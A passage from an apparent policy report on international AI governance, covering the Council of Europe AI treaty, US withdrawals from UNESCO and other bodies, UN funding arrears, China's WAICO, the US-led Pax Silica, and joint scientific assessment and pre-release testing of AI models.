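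The compromise brought in the United States, at least formally. It signed the treaty on the opening day in September 2024, together with the United Kingdom, Israel, the EU, Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

No signatory had ratified the convention when the Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU do so, and it was not yet in force. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification would count toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. EU countries left signing to the EU, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The treaty would enter into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. The Council of Europe's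 treaty office publishes the official record of later ratifications under treaty number 225.

The timing shows a risk in weakening a treaty's wording to secure a state's participation. The Biden administration negotiated the compromise and signed the treaty, but four months later a government that rejects global governance of AI took office, and it has no duty to ratify. The concession stays in the treaty even if the United States never joins, and any other party can use it. Similarly, American negotiators won provisions for emissions trading in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States then signed but never ratified.

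A defender of the compromise could argue that other countries wanted the same flexibility, and that without it the treaty might have attracted few members from outside Europe. This is a fair point, but it would be more convincing if the negotiators had limited the option to a fixed period or to states that ratified by a certain date.

### Does wide participation make commitments shallow?

The declarations seem to confirm the common belief among treaty scholars that an agreement can be broad or deep but not both. Much of the reasoning comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, which defines an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper argues that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little more than states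 would do anyway. Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

That article is mainly about compliance. The three developed the argument about membership in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), which concluded that a group can cooperate more deeply if it starts with the most willing states and admits the others later.

Michael Gilligan disputed the trade-off in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), showing that it depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same level of policy. If members can commit to different levels, a reluctant state can join at a low level without lowering the others' commitments.

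Suppose ten states would accept limits of different strength, from 1 for the most reluctant to 10 for the keenest. If a treaty must set the same limit for every member, one with all ten states can go no higher than 1, for a total of 10. A treaty with only the five keenest states could set the limit at 6, for a total of 30. But if each state commits to its own maximum, all ten can join and the total is 55.

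The summits fit the trade-off only loosely. Support grew from 28 states to 90 while the language on severe risks faded, and every endorser had to accept identical wording, a condition under which Gilligan would also expect a trade-off. But the summits' hosts and the US government also changed over that period. The Paris host seems to have left out severe risks because it had little interest in them. Strong language is also different from depth as Downs and his co-authors defined it. The Bletchley text was blunt about catastrophe but required almost nothing, and the Seoul plan for thresholds had no visible effect on the next declaration.

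A small membership makes a deep agreement possible, but the members still have to want one. REAIM's 2026 text had fewer endorsers than the previous one, yet it no longer included the pledge on nuclear weapons.

The Council of Europe treaty's provisions on companies support Gilligan's argument. Each party chooses its own approach to regulating companies, so the EU could accept American participation without weakening its own law. The security exemptions are closer to the case of a uniform standard, because they lowered the minimum for every party at once.

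Flexible commitments help most when contributions add up, as with incident reports or published research. They help much less with a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone. Stopping anyone from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons is such a good. In the ten-state example, the total rises to 55, but the world's protection against such a release is still 1 because the most reluctant state is still at 1.

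## Leaving organisations and withholding money

A government can decide within hours not to endorse a summit declaration, but leaving an international organisation usually takes a year or more because the founding treaty normally sets the terms of withdrawal. A government can also remain a member and stop paying without giving notice, and it keeps its seat and vote for some time.

### How a state leaves

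Under UNESCO's constitution, as printed by UNESCO (1961), a member withdraws by giving notice to the Director-General, and the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year. The member still owes any dues outstanding on that date. The wait lasts between one year and almost two, depending on when the notice arrives. The United States announced its departure on 22 July 2025, and the U.S. State Department (2025) said the country would remain a full member until 31 December 2026.

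The details of withdrawal differ in other treaties. Members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization cannot leave during their first four years, according to the text in Garant's *Article XIX. Withdrawal*. After that, they must give a year's notice and pay dues for the whole calendar year in which the notice takes effect.

The waiting period gives the other members time to plan a smaller budget and everyone time to bargain. A government can also take its notice back. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) notes that the United States announced exits from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Universal Postal Union during the first Trump administration, and that neither took effect. The United States stayed in the postal union after winning lower costs.

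Leaving doesn't have to end all contact. A former member can ask to be an observer, as the United States did in 2017. UNESCO's treaties are separate from membership, and a source at UNESCO told Courthouse News that the United States would keep its place on the World Heritage Committee. Any UN member has a right to rejoin UNESCO, so the main questions about returning are financial.

### Three American exits from UNESCO

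The reasons in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's briefing *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, the U.S. State Department's *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO* (2017), and the department's 2025 statement.

| Notice | Effective | Main reasons given | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 31 December 1984 | Politicisation, poor budget discipline | 2003 |
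| October 2017 | 31 December 2018 | Mounting arrears, need for reform, "anti-Israel bias" | 2023 |
| July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | "Divisive" causes, focus on the UN's development goals, Palestinian membership | – |

The United States' second exit from UNESCO began with non-payment. After UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, two American laws from the 1990s required the government to stop funding the organisation. The United States withheld about $80 million a year, lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in November 2013, and by 2017 owed more than $550 million. It then cited these arrears as a reason to leave. When it rejoined, it pledged to repay $619 million.

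The United States rejoined UNESCO partly because of AI. *U.S. to leave UNESCO, again, 2 years after rejoining* (Petrequin, 2025) reports that the Biden administration was concerned that China was filling the gap in UNESCO's policymaking, notably on AI standards. The United States is now leaving again over disputes unrelated to AI, and will lose its say in UNESCO's AI work as a result.

UNESCO says it can absorb the loss of American money. That money now makes up 8% of its budget, and private contributions have doubled since 2018, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025). The 8% is a share of the total budget, so it isn't comparable with the older figure of 22%, which was a share of members' compulsory dues. The expected American payment for 2025 was $75 million, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the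 Third Time*, which is close to the $80 million a year the United States used to withhold. The American contribution has therefore not shrunk much, while UNESCO has found more money elsewhere.

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, while the United States was outside the organisation. The recommendation is not legally binding, and the American withdrawal doesn't change its text. Members have modest duties to submit any UNESCO recommendation to their national authorities and to report on what they have done about it. When the United States leaves at the end of 2026, it will no longer have those duties or a vote on revisions. UNESCO also helps governments assess whether they are ready to regulate AI, and the withdrawal threatens that work more because it depends on funding.

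Brookings' *What the US Loses by Exiting UNESCO* (2025) argues that other countries, including China, will be eager to fill the gap. They may well be, but the previous American absence is not strong evidence that China would get its way. During that absence, in 2021, members adopted a text that says nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance.

### The list of 66

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them within the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes these bodies as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. None of the 66 works mainly on AI, but the official list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes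 several that deal with digital policy or assess science.

| Body on the list | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Freedom Online Coalition | Governments that defend human rights online; has issued statements on AI |
| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Helps countries build cybersecurity skills |
| UN Conference on Trade and Development | Advises developing countries on technology, including AI |
| UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs | Hosts the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum |
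| UN University | Carries out research, some of it on AI |
| UN System Chief Executives Board | Coordinates UN agencies, including their AI work |
| Intergovernmental panels on climate change and on biodiversity | Assess published science for governments |

The two scientific panels are the bodies most similar to the UN's AI panel. Governments approve the scientific panels' summaries line by line, so a state that leaves gives up its influence over the wording.

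For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part or to pay, as far as the law allows. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that some of these bodies, such as the UN University and the Chief Executives Board, have no member states, so there is no membership to give up. They also note that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, of which only "a handful" are on the list. "A handful" may be a little low, since the list also includes treaty-based bodies such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, but most of the 66 entities listed are coalitions, funds, programmes or offices. In late October 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) still described the United States as "in the process of withdrawing" from more than 30 UN bodies.

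The main AI forums are not on the list. The United States stayed in the OECD, which runs the Global Partnership on AI, and in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards and is headed by an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. It also remains a party to the CCW and a member of the G7. In its budget request for 2026, the administration proposed cutting most UN funding but named the ITU among the organisations it still wanted to support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025).

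Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see an "a-la-carte approach", in which the United States leaves smaller bodies where it has less influence and stays where it has formal power, as in the Security Council and the World Bank. The OECD fits this pattern, because its consensus rule gives the United States a veto. But more exits are possible. According to the January order, the president's review is continuing, and in September the United States left a European anti-corruption watchdog, as ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports.

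### Staying without paying

The General Assembly sets each member's compulsory share of the UN's regular budget, which is 22% for the United States, 20% for China and 6.9% for Japan. The American share of peacekeeping costs is 26.15%, but in 1994 Congress capped payments at 25%, so debt can build up even when the government pays everything Congress allows.

On 30 September 2026 the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion, of which $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) slightly overstates the halt in payments when it says the United States stopped paying its UN contributions "altogether" in 2025. The Congressional Research Service records a transfer of about $680 million for peacekeeping that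 October.

Five months earlier, Legis1 put the two debts at $2.04 billion and $2.25 billion. The regular-budget debt then fell by almost exactly $725 million, the size of the planned payment reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, so the United States probably made that payment. Peacekeeping debt rose by nearly as much, so the total barely changed.

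Non-payment can be harder for an organisation to manage than a departure. If a member responsible for 22% of the budget leaves, the others can each pay about 28% more to keep the same programme, or agree on a smaller one. If the member stays but doesn't pay, the budget still includes its 22%, and managers learn only during the year how much cash they have.

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that falls behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due for the previous two full years. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel's experts, the United Nations noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears back below this limit.

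The United States is close to that limit. Its compulsory contributions for 2026 are about $2.2 billion, according to congressional testimony by Schaefer (2026), and the 2025 budgets imply a similar sum. Two years' dues are therefore about $4.4 billion, and it owed $4.26 billion in September. These figures are rounded, and the UN makes its own calculation at the start of each year. The United States could lose its vote if it leaves a few more bills unpaid, though a modest payment in December could prevent this.

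If the United States lost its General Assembly vote under Article 19 for unpaid dues, decisions on AI would change little. The February vote on the panel's experts would have been 117 to 1 instead of 117 to 2. The United States would keep its Security Council veto and its power to block consensus in the CCW. The penalty hurts small countries more, because an equal vote is often their main source of influence.

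Withholding money has not given the United States control over the Assembly either. In July 2026 it threatened to reassess its funding if members extended the term of the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, and they voted overwhelmingly to do so (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*). The United States already withholds billions, so it has less funding left to threaten to withhold.

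### The cash shortage and the UN's AI work

In January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned ambassadors of "imminent financial collapse" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the $3.72 billion for 2025. The UN also planned to abolish about 2,900 posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*.

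It is hard to show that the UN's cash shortage damaged its AI work in any particular way. The scientific panel published its report on schedule, and the first Global Dialogue went ahead. The shortage probably had more effect on the design of the two bodies. The UN was already short of cash in August 2025, when the General Assembly set them up without a new budget and left them to rely on donors. But the negotiators also wanted a text that no government would oppose, and that alone might have ruled out new compulsory dues.

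In 2017 the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons had to cancel its first session, planned for August, because several parties, notably Brazil, had not paid their share of the convention's costs. The group did not meet until November.

### Why states leave, and whether others follow

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched press reports and archives for exits from 534 organisations. They found 488 between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals and the rest suspensions. Withdrawals averaged three or four a year worldwide, with no recent increase. Newspapers may have missed early exits from obscure bodies, but counting those would raise the past rate and so strengthen the finding that withdrawals have not increased. The data do not cover the American exits of 2025 and 2026.

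States are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have diverged from those of other members. Declining power also makes them more likely to leave, since their bargaining position will only get worse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to force change, and report that about 90% of threats to leave are not carried out. They find no consistent link with nationalism or populism, although Choi (2022) found that nationalism does matter.

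The bargaining explanation fits the American exit from UNESCO in 1984 better than the exit now under way. In a letter reproduced in *United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, the Secretary of State wrote that evidence that might have changed the decision was "not present", which implies that reforms could have changed it. In 2025 the American complaints included Palestinian membership and development goals that every UN member had adopted, so there was little UNESCO could offer in return for the United States staying.

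Many states come back. The 2026 brief says about half of them do, while an earlier article by the same two scholars says 40%.

One state's departure does not usually lead others to leave, but the risk is greater when that state is powerful. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017, including France and Belgium. The United Kingdom and Singapore followed the United States out of UNESCO in 1985, and Argentina announced that it would leave the WHO about two weeks after the United States did in 2025. Countries that leave together may share a grievance rather than be copying a leader, as when several whaling states left the International Whaling Commission when it restricted their catch.

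When a state leaves an organisation, the remaining members may find it easier to agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that WHO members might not have reached their pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations. This is conjecture, and a treaty without the United States covers less of the world.

### Whether the organisation survives

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. On average, a withdrawal had no clear effect on an organisation's survival, and neither did several withdrawals at once. After a founding member announced its exit, the risk that the organisation would die in the next year was about five times higher, with a wide margin of error of roughly 1.4 to 20 times. Founders may also leave because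 an organisation is already failing, as happened with the Warsaw Pact.

The article also found that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left, but this result is much weaker than it looks. The estimate is so extreme that almost certainly no organisation died in the year after such an exit. But there were only 100 of these exits, and about 0.7% of organisations die each year, so there was roughly an even chance of seeing no deaths even if the exits had no effect. The article reports mostly similar results over longer periods.

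The individual cases support the more modest conclusion that organisations can usually survive the loss of a powerful member. Of the 51 that lost one, five died. By the article's count, the United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six of them, and none of the 12 died. That count seems to omit the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 by not signing a new agreement, and which died in 1990.

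Survival is also a low standard. An organisation counts as surviving if it has three members, keeps a secretariat and holds a full meeting once in ten years. The UN Industrial Development Organization survived after the United States left in 1996, but lost a quarter of its budget and had to cut staff.

The United States helped found UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes. UNESCO is 81 years old and has already survived two American exits. Research cited in the article found that young and small organisations shut down more often, which makes the AI bodies less secure.

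## Rival organisations and closed partnerships

A government that is unhappy with an international organisation can put up with it, leave, or found another body with different members and rules. Founding a new body takes money, diplomatic effort and willing partners, so states usually try to change an existing one first.

### When a new body is worth its cost

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane gave that name to states' use of one international institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. States may move an issue to an existing body that suits them better ("regime shifting") or found a new one ("competitive regime creation"). They tend to do this when the old body has refused to reform and they have a credible alternative.

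Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency, whose members all belonged to the OECD, paid too much attention to fossil fuels and nuclear power. They opened the new agency to all UN members.

The 0-to-10 scale from the Geneva example shows when founding a rival makes sense. Suppose an old forum has a text at 8 and a dissatisfied state prefers 3, which is 5 points away. With like-minded partners, the state could write a text at 4, only 1 point from what it wants. If the burden of founding the new body is equivalent to 2 points, the state comes out 2 points ahead. The old forum could keep that state by moving its text to 6, since the state would then be equally well off staying or leaving.

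A credible threat to found a rival organisation can change an older body's rules even if nobody carries it out. Whether the rules get weaker or stronger depends on who is dissatisfied. A state that wants loose rules uses the threat to weaken them, but the pro-treaty majority in the Geneva weapons talks could use it to get stricter ones.

### Shopping among forums

When several bodies cover the same subject, a state can take each matter to the one most likely to side with it, a practice scholars call forum shopping. In 1996, for example, the United States wanted to challenge Canadian restrictions on foreign magazines. The North American trade agreement largely exempted cultural industries, so the United States complained to the World Trade Organization instead, and won.

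Marc Busch argues in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007) that governments also consider precedent when choosing where to bring a trade dispute. Even if a state expects to win in either forum, it may prefer a regional ruling that affects only a few neighbours, or a global one that it can use against everybody.

AI bodies don't judge disputes between states, so a government chooses among them mainly for their wording and the partners they offer. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024 and joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2026. Joining both is legitimate, but if a state belongs to two forums and has to answer to neither, it can follow the weaker text whenever the stronger one is inconvenient. Standards can then fall in practice even if nobody has weakened either text.

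Daniel Drezner, in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), argues that a growing number of overlapping bodies tends to help powerful states, which can afford to send experts to all of them and have the influence to move an issue from one to another. This is probably true of writing rules, but when two great powers are competing for members, a small state can benefit from considering what both offer.

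### WAICO's first sixteen months

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

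According to The Next Web, no country formally announced that it was joining until the signing on 16 July 2026. Twenty-nine states signed that day. Dominica followed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

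That made 37 members, and a 38th had joined by November. The fullest list of the 37 is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. It counts 16 states in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the larger members.

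SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's territory and population. This is generous, since their share of world population is about 40% by ordinary figures. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that share.

China's legislature voted to ratify WAICO's founding agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China had moved quickly, but one ratification can't bring a multilateral treaty into force. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still talking about getting the organisation running, Yicai reports. By mid-November WAICO had members and a host city, but little of the organisation itself was in place.

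### A council in Shanghai

The founding agreement sets up a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The United States could therefore attend without joining if it and the Council both agreed.

How far the other members can restrain China will depend on how the Council votes and who pays. If each state has one vote and a majority decides, 37 members could outvote the host. If the Council needs consensus, China could block any decision, but so could a small member such as Lesotho. The Council could also weight votes by financial contribution, as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier, largely does. China has about a quarter of the votes there, enough to block the most important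 decisions.

Formal votes may matter less than staff and money. If China pays for most of the programmes and supplies most of the trainers, it will have a large say in what WAICO does, whatever the voting rules. In August, Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies wrote in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how the organisation worked or was funded.

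### Training comes before safety

Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims. Its founding agreement promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But safety isn't among the three priorities that Chinese officials announced for its work:

- Help developing countries build AI capacity, through training, technical cooperation, policy exchanges and joint research.
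- Match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source projects.
- Support the UN and carry out the Global Digital Compact.

The emphasis seems to have shifted since 2025, when Ma expected the organisation to start with guidelines. It still has a role in technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising standards and making systems work together among the organisation's main functions. Standards can include safety tests, but they can equally deal with data formats.

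The priorities do match what many governments say they want. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry without trained staff or enough computers has an obvious reason to worry about these shortages before the loss of control of an advanced model.

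Building AI capacity can improve safety, because officials who understand AI are better able to inspect it. Blablová also sees a possible benefit in the spread of Chinese models. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing of these models, users in many countries would be safer. But WAICO may not do this, and if it helps members deploy models faster than they learn to test them, it could make users less safe.

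### Why states sign up

China is offering help that many governments need. President Xi Jinping announced training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather-warning system. China also offered 5,000 training places at the conference in July 2026, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS).

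States also appear to give up little by joining. In July 2026, CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster, reported an assurance that members will stay free to work with third parties and will face no unnecessary limits on their AI development. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba have even less to lose, because American sanctions or export controls already restrict what technology they can buy.

Governments may also join to be heard. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to The Next Web. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the next day he told the Shanghai conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." His presence made it easier for governments to join without appearing to turn against the UN.

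Technology alone doesn't explain why a state would join WAICO, because it could get much of what China offers without joining. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them, and China offered the training places to developing countries in general. Membership probably adds a better relationship with China, an early say in how the organisation works and perhaps priority for what China offers. Blablová describes WAICO as mostly "an institutionalized container" for activities that China already carries out with individual countries.

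The offer of cheap models also depends on companies that have to make money. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who is also quoted by CEIAS, argues that open models spread quickly because anyone can run them, but that for the same reason nobody can charge much extra for them. China may therefore lead in technology and still have few profitable AI companies. If those companies begin to keep their best models closed, WAICO's members will have less to gain, although they will still have the weights they have already downloaded.

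### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the early partners. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten more joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: the EU, three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. More than twelve other countries took part as affiliates.

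Most of these partners control something that the AI industry needs. The Netherlands makes chip-making machines, Chile has lithium and a great deal of copper, Argentina has lithium, and Panama controls a major shipping route. An agreement among such countries can be useful even if it doesn't include the rest of the world.

Pax Silica is a club because it can reserve some benefits for its members. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for a system that would check where chips, AI hardware and minerals came from and speed approved shipments through ports and customs. The first trial is planned for Panama, and if it succeeds, the system will spread to other Pax Silica economies. Countries outside the group would not get the faster clearance, which gives them a reason to join and removes much of the free-riding problem.

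The money on offer is modest. The department expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, according to Tanner and colleagues, so the total can't exceed $150 million. Trust is the more important benefit, because a trusted partner can hope for easier access to American technology and for investment from American companies. Neither is guaranteed, since the founding declaration isn't binding and a later administration could change the terms.

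### The American case against global governance

The Washington summit also produced the Declaration on AI Opportunity, the "pro-growth" statement that the United States and 34 other countries signed in June. Pax Silica had only 24 signatories, so at least 11 states signed the declaration without belonging to the partnership.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, said governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, not as something to restrict. He criticised "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should build and control every layer of its own technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs while relying on trusted partners for the rest. The Indian news agency IANS reported his remarks in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

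Landau went further, arguing that American companies, not governments, had built the most advanced AI, and that no "state-directed rival" could keep up with free-market countries that worked together. He then spoke of the need to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" in bodies such as the UN and WAICO.

This is a reasonable argument against a world regulator that would license every new model. Such a body could be slow, and governments might use it to hold back their competitors. But the two organisations Landau named are nothing like that, since the UN's scientific panel can't regulate and WAICO has promised not to constrain its members. The success of private companies also doesn't solve the problem of public goods, because a company has little reason to pay for safety work that mostly benefits people in other countries.

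American policy has also been less predictable than Helberg suggests. Blablová cites the brief licensing requirement for foreign access to models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and government reviews of advanced models before release. A country that relies on trusted partners for most of its technology has to consider how quickly those partners might change policy. That risk is the best argument for the digital sovereignty that Helberg rejects, although few countries could afford to build every layer of the technology themselves.

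A Chinese research institute makes a related criticism, contrasting WAICO's openness with American export controls and exclusive small groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The contrast is partly fair, since any state can apply to WAICO, but the institute leaves out that one member can still dominate an open organisation.

Many of Pax Silica's partners evidently don't share Landau's view of the UN. Germany and Japan help pay for the scientific panel, Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations that created it, and a diplomat from El Salvador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue less than two weeks after the Washington summit. These governments seem to have joined Pax Silica for the supply chains, and Washington didn't make them give up their work at the UN.

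### What each side offers the undecided

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty, with a council and secretariat | Non-binding declaration |
| Size in 2026 | 38 founding members | 24 signatories, plus affiliates |
| Main offer | Training, joint projects, help with open models | Secure supplies, faster shipments, closer ties with American companies |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 15% to 25% | 75% to 85% |
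| Main risk for a member | Dependence on Chinese systems and standards | Dependence on changing American policy |

The ranges for computing power are based on the UN panel's figures for the two leading states and do not assign the remaining 10% to either side. Pax Silica has more to offer a country that just wants access to the largest machines, but China's offer may be more attractive to one that wants models it can run and adapt itself at low cost.

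Of the ten new partners that joined Pax Silica in June, only Kazakhstan also signed the WAICO agreement. Its deputy prime minister signed in Shanghai less than three weeks after the Washington summit, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Kazakhstan has minerals that American companies want and a long border with China, so it would lose a lot by choosing only one side. Few undecided states have as much to offer both sides, but others can at least delay choosing until they are forced to.

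### Splitting the rules or widening the circle

Critics fear that rival bodies will divide the world's rules and its expertise. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, sees WAICO as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions around state control of information. He thinks WAICO can spread China's approach without replacing existing forums. It can train officials, set standards and build networks, and its members can then promote that approach in those forums, which still have more influence. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

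Both mechanisms are plausible, and technical choices can last a long time. Once a ministry has trained its staff on one country's systems, switching to another's is expensive. But there is little evidence yet that WAICO has changed any member's rules. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

Divided expertise could do harm even where the rules agree. Suppose the same dangerous fault appears in two countries, and one reports it to partners in Shanghai and the other to partners in Washington. Each group sees a single odd failure, when together they would have seen a pattern. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica currently has incident reporting as a main task, so this is a risk for the future. It would become more serious if governments began sharing safety information only with friendly states.

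Supporters reply that the field was already divided and that most countries had no part in it. China's Economic Daily, in a commentary on the ratification, complains that governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented. Fragmentation is an odd reason to found another body, but the complaint about representation is justified. Only four of WAICO's first 37 members (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

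By July 2026, however, all 37 had a right to attend the UN's Global Dialogue, so WAICO did not give them their first seat. The stronger case for WAICO is that it may give them a permanent seat in an organisation with staff and programmes, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank offers some evidence that a rival can push older institutions to change. In 2010 the International Monetary Fund agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share of its votes, but the US Congress held up the reform for five years. Several of America's European allies joined China's new bank in 2015, over American objections, and Congress approved the reform that December. Obama administration officials had cited the bank as one of several reasons for Congress to act. Despite the rivalry, the bank financed many of its early projects jointly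 with the World Bank.

WAICO has produced no comparable change so far. Negotiations on the General Assembly's own panel and Dialogue began six months before Li's proposal, so their creation a month after it was probably not a response. Pax Silica's growth in 2026 could be partly a reaction to China's diplomacy, but the United States also had its own reasons to want secure supplies of minerals and chips.

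On the evidence up to December 2026, WAICO has done more to widen participation in AI governance than to create conflicting rules, mainly because it has barely begun to write rules. Pax Silica is more likely to divide access to technology, since speeding up approved shipments means treating others differently. Both remain fairly harmless to wider cooperation as long as states can belong to both and continue to work through the UN. That would change if Washington made access to chips conditional on leaving WAICO, or if WAICO adopted standards that American systems could not meet. Kazakhstan would then have to choose between them, as would many governments with much less bargaining power.

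## Shared scientific assessment and joint testing of AI models

Governments that cannot agree on rules for AI can still ask scientists what AI systems are able to do. They can sponsor a shared assessment, in which experts review published research, or have their own institutes test the same model and compare results. If a state withdraws, the loss to the others depends on what it had contributed.

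| What a state supplies | Example | What the others lose if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Australia nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report | Usually one voice among many, but sometimes the only native speakers of a language |
| Money and staff | The United Kingdom commissioned that report and supplies most of its secretariat | The project itself, unless another sponsor takes over |
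| Access to models | American and British institutes tested a new OpenAI model together before its release | Evidence that outsiders cannot find in published research |
| Political backing | China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel | A reason for that government to take the findings seriously |

Experts are usually the easiest to replace because they can take part without their government. Australia's official adviser came from its national science agency, but *International AI safety report 2026* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names four Australian civil-society and industry groups that contributed.

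Access to unreleased models is the hardest state contribution to replace. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the American and British institutes had a limited period to test o1 before OpenAI released it in December 2024. Such access depends on the company as well as the government, so a state contributes partly by having a good working relationship with its own developers.

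### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a common evidence base on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned a report to provide it, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, leads the report.

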